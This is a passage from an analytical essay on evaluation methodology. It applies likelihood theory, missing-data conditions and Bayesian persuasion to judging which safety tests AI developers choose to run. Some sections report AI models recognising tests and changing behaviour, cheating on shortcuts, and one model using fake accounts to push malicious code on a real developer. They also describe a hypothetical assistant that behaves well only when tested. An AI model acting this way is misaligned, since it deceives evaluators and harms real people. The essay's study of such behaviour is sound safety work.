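Dawid replies that Mayo has replaced Birnbaum's principle with another. Under Birnbaum's equation, two pieces of evidence are the same, but neither analysis has to be discarded in favour of the other. In *Rejoinder*, Mayo (2014) points out that Birnbaum's own wording includes "ignoring" the structure of the mixture, and accuses Dawid of assuming the theorem is sound instead of showing it. Peña and Berger trace the disagreement to Mayo's version of sufficiency, which is about the output of a method, while her version of conditionality is about the conclusion a person draws. If both principles are about conclusions, the proof works.

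The significance levels in the example show the conflict that Birnbaum's theorem predicts. Gandenberger points out that each premise by itself is compatible with using error probabilities as evidence, and that the proof is meant to show that the two together are not. Hennig also accepts the proof, and thinks frequentists should respond by rejecting sufficiency in such a general form. The summary "3 in 12" leaves out the team's plan, which a frequentist needs to calculate a significance level.

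### What error rates are still for

Birnbaum later turned against the likelihood principle. Mayo recounts that by 1968 he found it plausible only when θ has two possible values, specified in advance. Otherwise, he thought, it allowed interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability". He came to favour the confidence concept, which requires that a method for measuring evidence seldom indicate strong evidence for a hypothesis when its rival is true, and do so much more often when the hypothesis is true.

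Birnbaum's exception applies when a question has only two possible answers and each answer fixes the probability of every result. Strong misleading evidence is then necessarily rare. If a set of results is at least 20 times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, a dangerous model can produce them at most 5% of the time. The invented example meets both conditions, because every dangerous model in it has a 90% chance of failing test A. Whether a real model is dangerous also has two answers, but knowing that it is dangerous does not fix the probability of each result, because real models can be dangerous to different degrees and some will be much harder to catch than others.

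Bjørnstad defends the likelihood principle by limiting its scope. He takes it to be about what the observed data show, not how well a method performs in repeated use, which he thinks statisticians should still study. Mayo rejects this division. She holds that judging a particular conclusion includes asking whether the method would have revealed a mistake in it, so error probabilities are part of the evidence.

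Even Peña and Berger, who defend the theorem, describe a case where overall error rates should decide the method. A factory repeatedly checks whether a machine is out of adjustment, using an old gauge or a more precise new one, whichever is available. Stopping the machine is expensive, and the company has calculated that a 5% false-alarm rate across all checks is best. If it applied a separate 5% limit to each gauge, as in Cox's example with two instruments, it would miss more faults and lose money. Gandenberger likewise concludes that one can accept the likelihood principle as a truth about evidence and still choose methods for their reliability.

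### Passing test B

When a coin picks the test, nearly everyone in this dispute would condition on the test it picked. Evans (2014), also discussing Mayo's paper, considers this uncontroversial when the chance step is physically part of the experiment. Kalbfleisch would condition on the coin's result first, and Mayo's objection depends on the same idea. Durbin's restricted principle also permits conditioning on the test, because here the minimal sufficient statistic includes the test's name.

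Gandenberger gives an example of how strange it would be to reject conditionality. A scientist measures a temperature with an excellent thermometer that he won in a bet ten years ago. If he had lost, he would now be using a bad one. Without conditionality, he would have to account for the bet in today's analysis. Most experiments probably have some chance event like this in their history, usually one that nobody could identify.

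For a plain pass on test B, the argument over error probabilities makes little difference either. The two likelihoods of a pass, 0.60 and 0.95, are B's miss rate and one minus its false-alarm rate, so readers who rely on likelihoods and readers who rely on error probabilities use the same two numbers. They disagree about results such as 3 harmful answers in 12 attempts, where the significance level depends on when the testers planned to stop. A developer that publishes its stopping plan along with the counts gives both kinds of reader what they need.

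Both readers also rely on the assumptions behind the likelihood. Mayo stresses that the sufficiency and likelihood principles apply only if the statistical model is adequate, and people often check a model by looking at details that a sufficient statistic leaves out. Testers who learn from each refusal will probably do better on attempt 12 than on attempt 1, so θ would not be constant. Three harmful answers in a row at the end of the session would suggest this, but a reader who sees only the count can't tell when they occurred.

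None of these positions justifies treating a developer's choice as a coin toss. Mayo keeps Birnbaum's condition that the chance device be unrelated to θ, and Gandenberger explicitly assumes that the choice of experiments is not informative about θ. If an engineer picked test B out of worry about test A, the reader can't use the theorem or any of the objections to it to work out how much evidence of safety passing B provides.

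## When the choice of evaluation can be ignored

A coin toss is not the only way of choosing a test that gives a reader no evidence about the model. To see which other choices have this property, we can treat the choice of evaluation as part of the data. Suppose a developer runs evaluation E and gets result x. For a given value of θ, the probability of both is

P(developer runs E and gets x | θ) = P(developer runs E | θ) × P(x | E, θ)

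where the vertical bar means "given". P(developer runs E | θ) is the choice probability. P(x | E, θ) is the likelihood that a reader would use if E had been the only test in existence. Dividing the value for a dangerous model by the value for a harmless one gives

overall likelihood ratio = ratio of the choice probabilities × likelihood ratio of the result

The likelihood ratio for a pass on test B is 0.63. If developers choose B equally often for dangerous and harmless models, the ratio of the choice probabilities is 1, so the reader can ignore the choice and use 0.63 alone. If the choice probabilities differ, the choice is also evidence, and a reader who uses 0.63 alone leaves it out.

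Whether the choice of evaluation can be ignored depends only on the ratio between the probability of making that choice with a dangerous model and the probability of making it with a harmless one. A developer that always runs B because it is cheap has a choice probability of 1 for both kinds of model, so its choice can be ignored, just as it could be if a fair coin had decided it. The two probabilities could also match by luck, if developers with dangerous models picked B half the time out of fear and developers with harmless models picked it half the time to save money. But an outsider could not know this, so a reader needs some reason to expect the probabilities to be equal.

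An informative choice doesn't invalidate the rest of the calculation. Berger and Wolpert consider an experimenter who would have chosen a certain experiment only if they suspected that θ was small. They conclude that the likelihood still contains all the evidence from the experiment itself, and that the choice should count as additional data.

### A second unknown for the developer

Readers don't know the choice probability, because it depends on the developer's budget, habits and motives. Statisticians use the term nuisance parameter for an unknown that affects the data but isn't what they want to learn about. Let η (eta) stand for everything about the developer that influences its choice of tests. In the best case,

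P(developer runs E and gets x | θ, η) = P(developer runs E | η) × P(x | E, θ)

so that η affects only the choice and θ affects only the result.

Berger and Wolpert suggest a thought experiment for deciding whether the reader can then ignore η, in which someone tells the reader its true value. If the reader would reach the same conclusion about θ whatever that value is, η is a "noninformative nuisance parameter", and the reader should reach that conclusion without being told the value. For example, a reader might put the probability of danger after a pass on B at 13.6% whether they learned that the developer was rich and thorough or poor and disorganised. That reader can also put it at 13.6% without knowing anything about the developer.

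The thought experiment can fail even when the formula splits in this way. Suppose careless developers are more likely both to build dangerous models and to choose weak tests. For any given level of carelessness, the choice of B gives no information about the model. But a reader who doesn't know how careless the developer is can learn about that from the choice of B, and therefore about the model. Berger and Wolpert therefore require that the reader consider θ and η independent before seeing the data.

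They also warn against permanently discarding η if more evidence may arrive. A reader who ignores a developer's choice of evaluations today might learn next year that its engineers had been avoiding certain tests. The old choices would then be informative, but only to someone who had kept a record of them.

The statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen developed a closely related idea, S-ancillarity. Unlike the chance device in Birnbaum's mixture experiments, an S-ancillary statistic can have an unknown distribution, as long as that distribution depends only on η, the distribution of the rest of the data given the statistic depends only on θ, and every value of η can occur with every value of θ. A choice of test made by flipping a coin with an unknown bias meets these conditions, and so does one that reflects a developer's unexplained preference for test B, provided that the preference has nothing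 to do with the model.

### Rubin's conditions for missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin arrived at the same separation from a practical problem. Survey respondents skip questions and patients drop out of trials, and analysts want to use the remaining data without modeling why the rest is missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the conditions under which they can. If a developer could have run tests A and B but ran only B, the result of A is missing data in this sense.

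Rubin gives two conditions for analyses based on likelihood or Bayes's rule. The first is that the data are missing at random, which means that, given the results the reader has, the probability of this particular pattern of gaps is the same whatever the missing results would have been. An engineer who avoids A because of a well-founded fear that the model would fail it violates this condition. The second is that the parameter governing the gaps is "distinct" from θ. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that every value of one parameter must be possible with every value of the other. An earlier version of Rubin's paper (1975) used "independent" for the Bayesian case, which also rules out the careless developers.

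A short calculation shows why these conditions produce the split. Let a stand for the result that A would have given. To find the probability of what the reader saw, add up the possibilities for a:

P(developer runs only B and gets x | θ, η) = Σₐ P(a and x | θ) × P(developer runs only B | a, x, η)

If the data are missing at random, the last factor is the same for every a, so it can move outside the sum. The sum that remains is the probability that B gives x, which depends only on θ:

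= P(developer runs only B | x, η) × P(x | B, θ)

When the developer chooses before seeing B's result, x does not influence the choice, and the equation is the same as Berger and Wolpert's.

| | Condition on the choice | Condition on the two unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Noninformative nuisance parameter | It depends on η and not on θ | Learning η would not change the conclusion about θ |
| S-ancillarity | It depends on η and not on θ | Any η can occur with any θ |
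| Rubin, for likelihood and Bayesian analysis | Given the results seen, it does not depend on the results not seen | Any η can occur with any θ, and for a Bayesian the two are independent |

Rubin calls these the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the gaps always gives correct conclusions. In a particular case, weaker conditions might be enough by luck, as when fear and thrift balanced out. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* proves that this cannot happen for statistical models with a technical property called completeness. For those models, the gaps can be ignored only if the data are missing at random.

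"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because which values are missing can depend heavily on things the analyst has observed. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an online textbook section, illustrates this with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, some weights are missing purely by chance, which statisticians call missing completely at random (MCAR). A scale might also fail more often on a soft surface. If someone recorded the surface, and the failures on each surface happen by chance, the weights are still missing at random (MAR).

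Statisticians have also used "missing at random" for two different conditions. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, distinguish a "realised" version, which covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred, from an "everywhere" version, which covers every pattern that could have occurred. Rubin's original definition was the realised one. Suppose a developer publishes the result of a quick screening test. If the result is clean, it tosses a coin to choose between tests A and B. If the result is alarming, its engineers study logs that they never publish and then pick whichever test they like. A reader who sees a clean screening and a pass on B can ignore the choice, because a coin made it and the engineers would have chosen only after an alarming screening.

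That is enough for readers who use likelihood ratios. Readers who use error probabilities average over results that could have occurred, including alarming screenings, so they have reason to care about the engineers. For them, Rubin also requires the data to be "observed at random", which means that the pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the observed results either.

### Facts that the reader shares

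Developers respond to evidence about their models when they choose tests. This isn't a problem if the reader has the same evidence. Let z be a set of facts available to both the developer and the reader. If the developer's choice depends on θ only through z, then among models with the same z, developers choose B as often for dangerous models as for harmless ones. The reader can therefore ignore the choice after taking z into account.

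In the earlier case, a worrying result from outside testers and a pass on B together put the probability of danger at 32%. If the developer picked B because of the outside result, a reader who has seen both results can stay at 32%, since the developer knew nothing relevant that the reader doesn't know. Raising the estimate because the choice of test looks suspicious would count the outside result twice. A reader who hadn't seen the outside result couldn't ignore the choice of B, because it would be a clue to that result.

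The shared fact may be unrelated to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken action against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explained that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened security, and that it was resuming most of its work at the start of October. If a model released in September has no AISI result from these evaluations, the pause is a public explanation that applies to every model released that month.

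### Seven ways of choosing a test

The conditions give fairly clear answers for some common ways of choosing, though most of the answers come with a proviso.

| How the developer chose | Can a reader ignore the choice? |
|---|---|
| By lottery | Yes, even if the reader doesn't know the odds |
| The law requires the test for every model | Yes |
| It fixed its set of tests before training the model | Yes, unless its plans for the model influenced the set |
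| By cost | Yes, if the cost is unrelated to how dangerous the model is |
| It dropped a test because earlier models had scored near the maximum | Yes, if the reader knows those scores and uses them |
| On early results from this model | Only if the reader has those results too |
| On a private suspicion about this model | No |

If the law requires an evaluation, the probability that the developer runs it is 1 for every model the law covers. If the law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, being tested is a sign of a larger and probably more capable model, so the reader should take the amount of computation into account. The law may also let the developer decide how hard to try to elicit the model's best performance, and that decision needs its own justification.

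A developer that fixes its tests before training can't have picked them because of something the model did, but it does know what it intends to build. If it planned to train the model on a great deal of virology, it might leave out virology tests, and the same plan would then explain both the dangerous capability and the missing test. Fixing the tests early is therefore most convincing when the developer also discloses its plans or uses the same tests for every model.

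Readers can often ignore a developer's choice of tests when it was based on cost or scheduling. If the laboratory needed for test A is busy until spring, it is busy whether the model is dangerous or harmless. But developers usually weigh the cost of a test against its expected usefulness, as Anthropic does when it leaves out trials that it thinks are unlikely to change its risk assessment. A company has to know something about the model to make that judgement. If it judges well, it will skip expensive trials more often for harmless models, so the absence of a trial is mildly reassuring. A choice that readers can't ignore therefore doesn't always count against the developer.

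A test on which earlier models scored near the maximum is a case of shared facts. The earlier models resemble the new one, so their scores are evidence about it, and the reader should use them even after the test has been retired. Those scores may be reassuring, as with near-perfect refusal of harmful requests, or worrying, as with a near-perfect score on a test of hacking skill. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, and that AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences. AISI could make that change without suspecting anything about the next model. But a reader who later sees only results from the harder simulations should remember that an earlier model could complete the old ones. The model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at one of these, a simulated industrial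 control system, so that simulation could still distinguish between models and would be a poor one to retire.

Choosing evaluations based on early results is harmless if the developer publishes those results with the final ones, because the choice then depends only on data the reader has. If the developer keeps the early results private, the reader is as badly off as if the choice had been based on a private suspicion. In Rubin's terms, an engineer who uses a model for weeks has run an informal test, and its results are missing from the report. How much the choice then reveals depends on how accurate the engineer's suspicions are.

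Often a reader can't tell which row of the table applies. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had released the model without AISI testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's pause might explain the missing hacking results, and a tight release schedule might explain the other missing results. But the results would also be missing if Anthropic had been worried about what AISI would find. A reader has to give some weight to each explanation, and can treat the choice as ignorable only to the extent that the innocent ones are credible.

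### Whether the test concerns the reader's question

Even if the choice of evaluation is ignorable, that is not enough if the test measures the wrong thing. Berger and Wolpert describe two experiments that each produce 10 successes and have identical likelihood functions. The likelihood principle applies only if the unknown success rates in the two experiments are "physically or conceptually the same quantity". Otherwise, it gives no reason to draw the same conclusion about both.

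Readers of safety reports often have to make this kind of transfer. The published results for GPT-5.4 Thinking were evidence about that model, and applying them to the Pro version required a further argument that the two would behave alike. The same goes for an early snapshot and the released model, or for a written virology exam and real laboratory work. In each case, readers have to judge how closely what the test measured is related to what they want to know, and a lottery would not help with that.

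Results are hardest to transfer from tests to ordinary use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that all evaluation assumes that behaviour in testing is informative about behaviour after release. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code on purpose. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once in use. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of tasks, at random, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A clean record would then reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

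Now suppose that a misaligned assistant recognises every test and behaves well in it. It is certain to pass all 1,000 tests, as an aligned assistant is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of misalignment stays at 50%. Even if only 1% of misaligned assistants could do this, a clean record would leave the probability of misalignment at about 1%, more than 200 times the original figure, and no number of further tests of the same kind would lower it much. The developer may have run every test it had and published every result. The error comes from treating behaviour in tests and behaviour in use as one unknown.

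### Models that suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and argues that it would let people trust evaluations however good models become at recognising them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge working from the model's internal activity concluded that the model had treated the situation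 as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need to know both to correct a published score.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. With one added line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only one environment of this kind, and calls the work very tentative. But if the newer model's drop is real, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is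 much weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 than it would have been about Fable 5.1.

Models can also do worse in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they studied, comparing how each handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if the purpose was wrong. If this holds more widely, readers can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every good score, because they would need to know what the model thought the test was for.

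The incident that led AISI to pause its tests shows how hard this can be to settle. Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated, but that the two organisations disagreed about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated. The better behaviour would probably carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but it would not if it depended on recognising the test.

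In AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The attacks may not have been just an artefact of the test, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

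## What the choice reveals about what the developer knows

When a developer's private knowledge of a model influences which test it runs, readers should count the choice of test as additional data, as Berger and Wolpert advise. This requires working out how strong that evidence is and whether it points towards danger.

### A pass that raises the probability of danger

Suppose engineers try out every new model informally before they choose a test. They become worried about 80% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. When they are worried they pick B, the weak test, and otherwise they pick A. The developer therefore runs B with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.3 if it is not, so the choice of B has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The pass has its usual ratio of 0.63, and the reader starts from odds of 0.25:

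0.25 × 2.67 × 0.63 ≈ 0.42

Of the 200 dangerous models, 160 take B and 96 of those pass. Of the 800 harmless models, 240 take B and 228 of those pass. So 96 of the 324 models that pass B, or 29.6%, are dangerous. A reader who ignores the developer's choice of evaluation would put the probability at 13.6%.

The reader began with a 20% probability that the model was dangerous. Learning that the developer chose test B raised it to 40%, and learning that the model passed lowered it only to 29.6%. The report has therefore made the model look more dangerous, even though its only result is a pass. A pass on B divides the odds of danger by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, so the report raises the reader's estimate if the choice of B multiplies the odds by more than that. For test A the threshold is 9.5, because a pass on A is much stronger evidence of safety.

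If picking B is evidence that a model is dangerous, picking A must be evidence against it. Of the 600 models given A, 40 (6.7%) are dangerous, and among those that pass, the share is 0.7%. A critic who would have become more suspicious whichever test the developer picked is making a mistake, because the average over both groups must still be 20%.

### Data or prior?

Elsewhere, Berger and Wolpert seem to treat the choice differently. They discuss an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the average is far from zero. A reader might suspect that the experimenter chose this plan because the true value could well be zero, and so might give zero a higher prior probability. Berger and Wolpert comment that the plan then affects only the prior, not "what the data says".

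The two remarks lead to the same conclusion, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter:

- choice counted as data: 0.25 × (2.67 × 0.63) ≈ 0.42
- choice counted in the prior: (0.25 × 2.67) × 0.63 ≈ 0.42

In the second method, the reader moves from 20% to 40% on learning that the developer picked B, and then treats the pass as if B had been the only test. Using both methods at once is a mistake, because a reader who raised the prior to 40% and then multiplied by 2.67 again would count the choice twice and end up at 53%.

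Putting the choice in the prior usefully separates what readers can agree on from what they can't. Everyone who accepts test B's error rates will use the 0.63, but the 2.67 depends on what a reader thinks of the developer. Berger and Wolpert make a similar point about a medical experiment with two treatments and a control group. The first treatment was not significantly better than the control group alone, even at the 10% level, but it was significantly better at the 2% level when the experimenter pooled the control group with the patients on the second treatment. The experimenter explained that nobody had expected the second treatment to work. The experimenter may have planned to pool the groups all along, or may have thought of it after seeing the data. Berger and Wolpert find it strange that anyone should have to guess an experimenter's thoughts to analyse hard data. They admit that a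 Bayesian may have to judge the explanation too, but say the doubt will then be "up front in the prior where it belongs".

### Developers that test hardest when they are worried

The same private worries could lead a careful developer to do the opposite. Suppose its engineers pick the strict test A when they are worried and B when they are not. The developer then runs A with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.3 if it is not, and runs B with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7.

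| | Coin picks the test | Worried developers pick B | Worried developers pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger after a pass on A | 2.6% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Probability of danger after a pass on B | 13.6% | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Dangerous models that pass, out of 200 | 70 | 100 | 40 |

In the last column, passing the weak test, B, is stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing the strict test, A. This is because these developers send most of the dangerous models to A, so the models left for B are mostly harmless. The careful policy is also the safest of the three. It lets through 40 dangerous models, compared with 100 under the evasive policy.

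Anthropic tends to skip uplift trials that it expects to change little, which suggests that it spends more on testing the models it finds more worrying. A reader who sees only a weak test can't tell from that choice alone whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk, because that depends on what the developer does when it is worried.

### Self-interest without private knowledge

Wanting a model to pass is different from knowing something about it, so a developer's interest in the result is not enough reason to mark down the tests it picked. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the difference with a prosecutor who wants a conviction but doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both put the probability of guilt at 30%, and the judge will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor openly chooses how to investigate,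 including which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, and has to report the full outcome.

A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. After an incriminating outcome, the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts, which happens in 60% of cases. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions but has nothing to correct for, because the prosecutor would have designed it the same way for any defendant.

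For an AI version, suppose a regulator approves a model if the probability of danger is at most 10%. The developer knows no more about the model than the regulator does, and it can design any test it likes. It will want every harmless model to pass, along with as many dangerous ones as the regulator will put up with. If a dangerous model passes with probability p, the odds of danger after a pass are 0.25 × p. A probability of 10% is odds of 1/9, so

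0.25 × p = 1/9, which gives p ≈ 0.44

Out of 1,000 models, all 800 harmless ones and about 89 of the 200 dangerous ones would pass, and the regulator would approve them all. A perfect test would have led to only 800 approvals. If the regulator knows the test's miss rate, it will correctly estimate that a model that passes has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it instead assumed test A's miss rate of 10%, it would estimate only 2.4%.

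The test can be a poor one for the regulator even if the estimate is correct. A 10% threshold implies that approving a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as approving a harmless one does good. The harm from the 89 dangerous approvals is then about equal to the benefit of the 800 harmless ones, so the regulator would do about as well by refusing every model. That is a good reason to demand a better test, but the estimate for a model that passed this one should stay the same.

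If tests A and B are the only ones available, a self-interested developer may even pick A, the stricter one. A pass on B leaves the probability of danger at 13.6%, which is above the regulator's threshold, so only A can win approval. If the regulator raised its threshold to 15%, the developer would switch to B, because 880 of the 1,000 models pass B and only 780 pass A. The developer's choice depends on the regulator's threshold, not on the model.

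This reasoning assumes that the developer has no private knowledge when it chooses a test, that readers know which test it chose, and that it reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend these assumptions with cases such as drug trials, whose designs companies must submit to the US drug regulator in advance, and public taste tests, where customers see both the test and the outcome. Readers don't have the same assurance when a developer first names a test in its safety report, next to a good score. The developer may also have run other tests in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that this possibility can make the developer less persuasive.

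Economists developed this theory for courts, product launches and drug approval. Kovařík and colleagues see a lot of room for game-theoretic work on AI evaluations and suggest information design as one source of general results. They caution that some existing frameworks assume players never forget what they have seen or done, which excludes some situations that arise in AI testing.

### Why a worried developer might copy a confident one

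Developers often know more about their models than readers do. Paris School of Economics' *Informed persuasion* (2021), a summary of research by Frédéric Koessler and Vasiliki Skreta, gives the example of a drug company that knows of some side effects and designs a trial that doesn't test for them. Consumers who understand this could infer the side effects from the trial's design. Courts sometimes reason this way. Alonso and Câmara (2017) point out in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts* that in some paternity cases, a man who won't take a DNA test automatically counts as the father.

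But a company that expects this inference has a reason to choose differently. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) studies a firm that knows whether its new product is good and picks a public pass-or-fail test for it. A tougher test fails more products, both good and bad. A firm with a bad product can copy the choice of a firm with a good one at no cost, and choosing differently would give it away. So both firms pick the same test, which economists call pooling, and customers learn only from the result. Both firms take a test because the good firm wants customers to see a result and the bad firm would expose itself by refusing.

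Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, reaches a similar conclusion for a sender that knows the truth and wants a yes-or-no approval. A sender with a bad product gains nothing from being recognised, so it always imitates a sender with a good one. Perez-Richet also considers how an observer should interpret an unexpected choice. The same reasoning applies to tests A and B when the regulator approves at a 10% probability of danger and expects every developer to pick A. If the regulator took a choice of B as a sign of confidence, worried developers would want to pick B too, so the regulator should treat B as the choice of an average developer. A pass on B would then leave the probability of danger at 13.6%, which is too high for approval. Every developer is therefore better off with A, including a worried one, which has a 61% chance of passing it.

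A small change in the rules can change which test everyone picks. In one of Perez-Richet's cases, the regulator would approve the product without any test, and the available tests range from vague to precise. A sender with a good product then prefers a very vague or very precise test to one in between. A very vague test leaves the approval in place whatever the result, and a very precise one is almost sure to confirm that the product is good, but a test in between might fail it by mistake. A slightly higher minimum standard for tests could therefore move everyone from the least informative test to the most informative one.

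### When the choice does separate developers

The results change if even small gains in trust matter to the developer, as they might if its customers and investors respond to small differences in risk. Suppose the developer wants to minimize the reader's average final estimate of danger. As before, the engineers' informal trials leave some developers worried, with a 40% chance that their model is dangerous, and others confident, with a 6.7% chance. The table shows the average estimate each group would produce.

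| Developer | How readers treat the choice | If it picks A | If it picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | They ignore it | 33% | 24% |
| Confident | They ignore it | 11% | 18% |
| Worried | They take B as a sign of worry | 22% | 40% |
| Confident | They take B as a sign of worry | 7% | 34% |

If readers ignore the choice, worried developers do better with B and confident ones do better with A. This produces the evasive pattern of the first example, in which readers' estimate after a pass on B should be 29.6%. So by ignoring the choice, readers give developers an incentive that makes the choice informative. Once readers take the choice into account, a worried developer does better by choosing A, as the confident ones do, and risking a failure. If all developers choose A, readers learn nothing from the choice, and the right estimate after a pass on A goes back to 2.6%.

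Copying works here because A is not quite strict enough to prevent it. Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, considers senders who can choose from a much wider range of tests, have imperfect private knowledge, and benefit from every improvement in the receiver's opinion. After ruling out outcomes that depend on implausible interpretations of unexpected choices, Hedlund finds that either the choice of test reveals what the sender privately knows, or the test's result settles the question without anyone needing to interpret the choice.

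Hedlund's explanation is that senders with good private news have less to fear from precise tests. For example, a confident developer passes test B 93% of the time and a worried one 81%, a gap of 12 percentage points. On test A they pass 89% and 61% of the time, a gap of 28 points. A confident sender can therefore move to ever stricter tests until a worried one would rather be recognised than risk copying it.

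An earlier version, *Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund 2014), describes some odd consequences. A confident sender usually has to take a stricter test than it would choose if everyone could see what it knew. It would therefore like to show its private evidence first, but the receiver may do better by refusing to look, because the stricter test will provide more information. A sender that picks an uninformative test reveals that it is worried, but this is never the worst news a receiver can get. The same is true of the figures for A and B, where a reader who recognises a worried developer estimates a 40% chance of danger, but a reader who sees an apparently confident developer's model fail test A estimates 56%.

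Perez-Richet's bad sender always copies because it gets nothing if the receiver recognises it. Hedlund's worried sender still keeps some of the receiver's trust, so it has something to lose by copying. What a developer hopes to get from its report determines which case is closer to AI. If it needs only to clear a known approval threshold, worried and confident developers will tend to pick the same test, and readers can ignore the choice. If it is competing for trust, readers should take an unusually strict test as a good sign and an unusually weak one as a bad sign. All of these theories also assume that developers expect readers to think hard about the choice, and the first two rows of the table show how much the conclusions depend on that assumption.

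### Picking the test that the model will pass

The multiplication used so far assumes that a dangerous model has a 60% chance of passing B regardless of why the developer picked B. That assumption is wrong if the developer knows something about how the model will do on a particular test.

Alonso and Câmara show how much such knowledge can matter. In their example, a defendant has a secret bank account in country A or country B, and the money is either legal or corrupt, with all four combinations equally likely. A prosecutor can investigate the banks of only one country, and the judge convicts only if certain of guilt. A prosecutor who doesn't know where the account is gets a conviction 25% of the time. A prosecutor who privately learns the country investigates the right banks and gets a conviction 50% of the time, even though the account's location is not evidence of guilt.

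A developer could use this kind of knowledge to avoid bad results. Suppose half of all models are strong in chemistry and half in biology, and 20% of each group are dangerous in their own field. A chemistry test catches every dangerous chemistry model but no dangerous biology model, and a biology test does the reverse. Harmless models pass both tests.

| How the developer picks its one test | Dangerous models that pass, out of 200 | Probability of danger after a pass |
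|---|---|---|
| By coin toss | 100 | 11.1% |
| It tests the model's strong field | 0 | 0% |
| It tests the other field | 200 | 20% |

Under all three policies, the developer runs the chemistry test on half of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones. The ratio of the choice probabilities is 1, so the choice alone reveals nothing about danger. But depending on the policy, a pass can be conclusive evidence that the model is harmless or no evidence. Readers therefore need to ask whether the developer privately knew something about how dangerous the model was, and whether it knew something about what the test would miss. A reader who knew the model's strong field would immediately spot the problem with the last policy, because a chemistry test of a biology model is obviously irrelevant.

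Private knowledge doesn't always help the party that has it. Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender who could run a fully informative test, or any blurred version of it, never gains on average by learning something privately beforehand, and may lose. An uninformed sender can commit to a test that mixes good cases with bad ones. An informed sender with a good case may want a test that proves the case is good, which makes the mixed test unworkable. The sender may then prefer what they call strategic ignorance, which means showing the receiver that it has no private information. For example, a prosecutor might avoid meeting a witness before the trial so that the judge knows they had no private conversation. A developer might likewise benefit from choosing its tests before its engineers have used the model. However, available tests of dangerous capabilities fall well short of fully informative,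 and private knowledge can be an advantage when tests are limited.

### When readers don't know the choice probabilities

Nobody outside the company knows whether its choice probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, so a reader who reports 29.6% as though the inputs were measurements is claiming too much. But a reader who ignores the choice is also making an assumption, that the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1. Berger and Wolpert favour robust Bayesian analysis, in which one repeats the calculation with a range of plausible assumptions and checks whether the conclusion changes. Here the reader needs to vary only the ratio for the test that the developer ran.

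| Ratio of the choice probabilities | Probability of danger after a pass on A | Probability of danger after a pass on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 7.3% |
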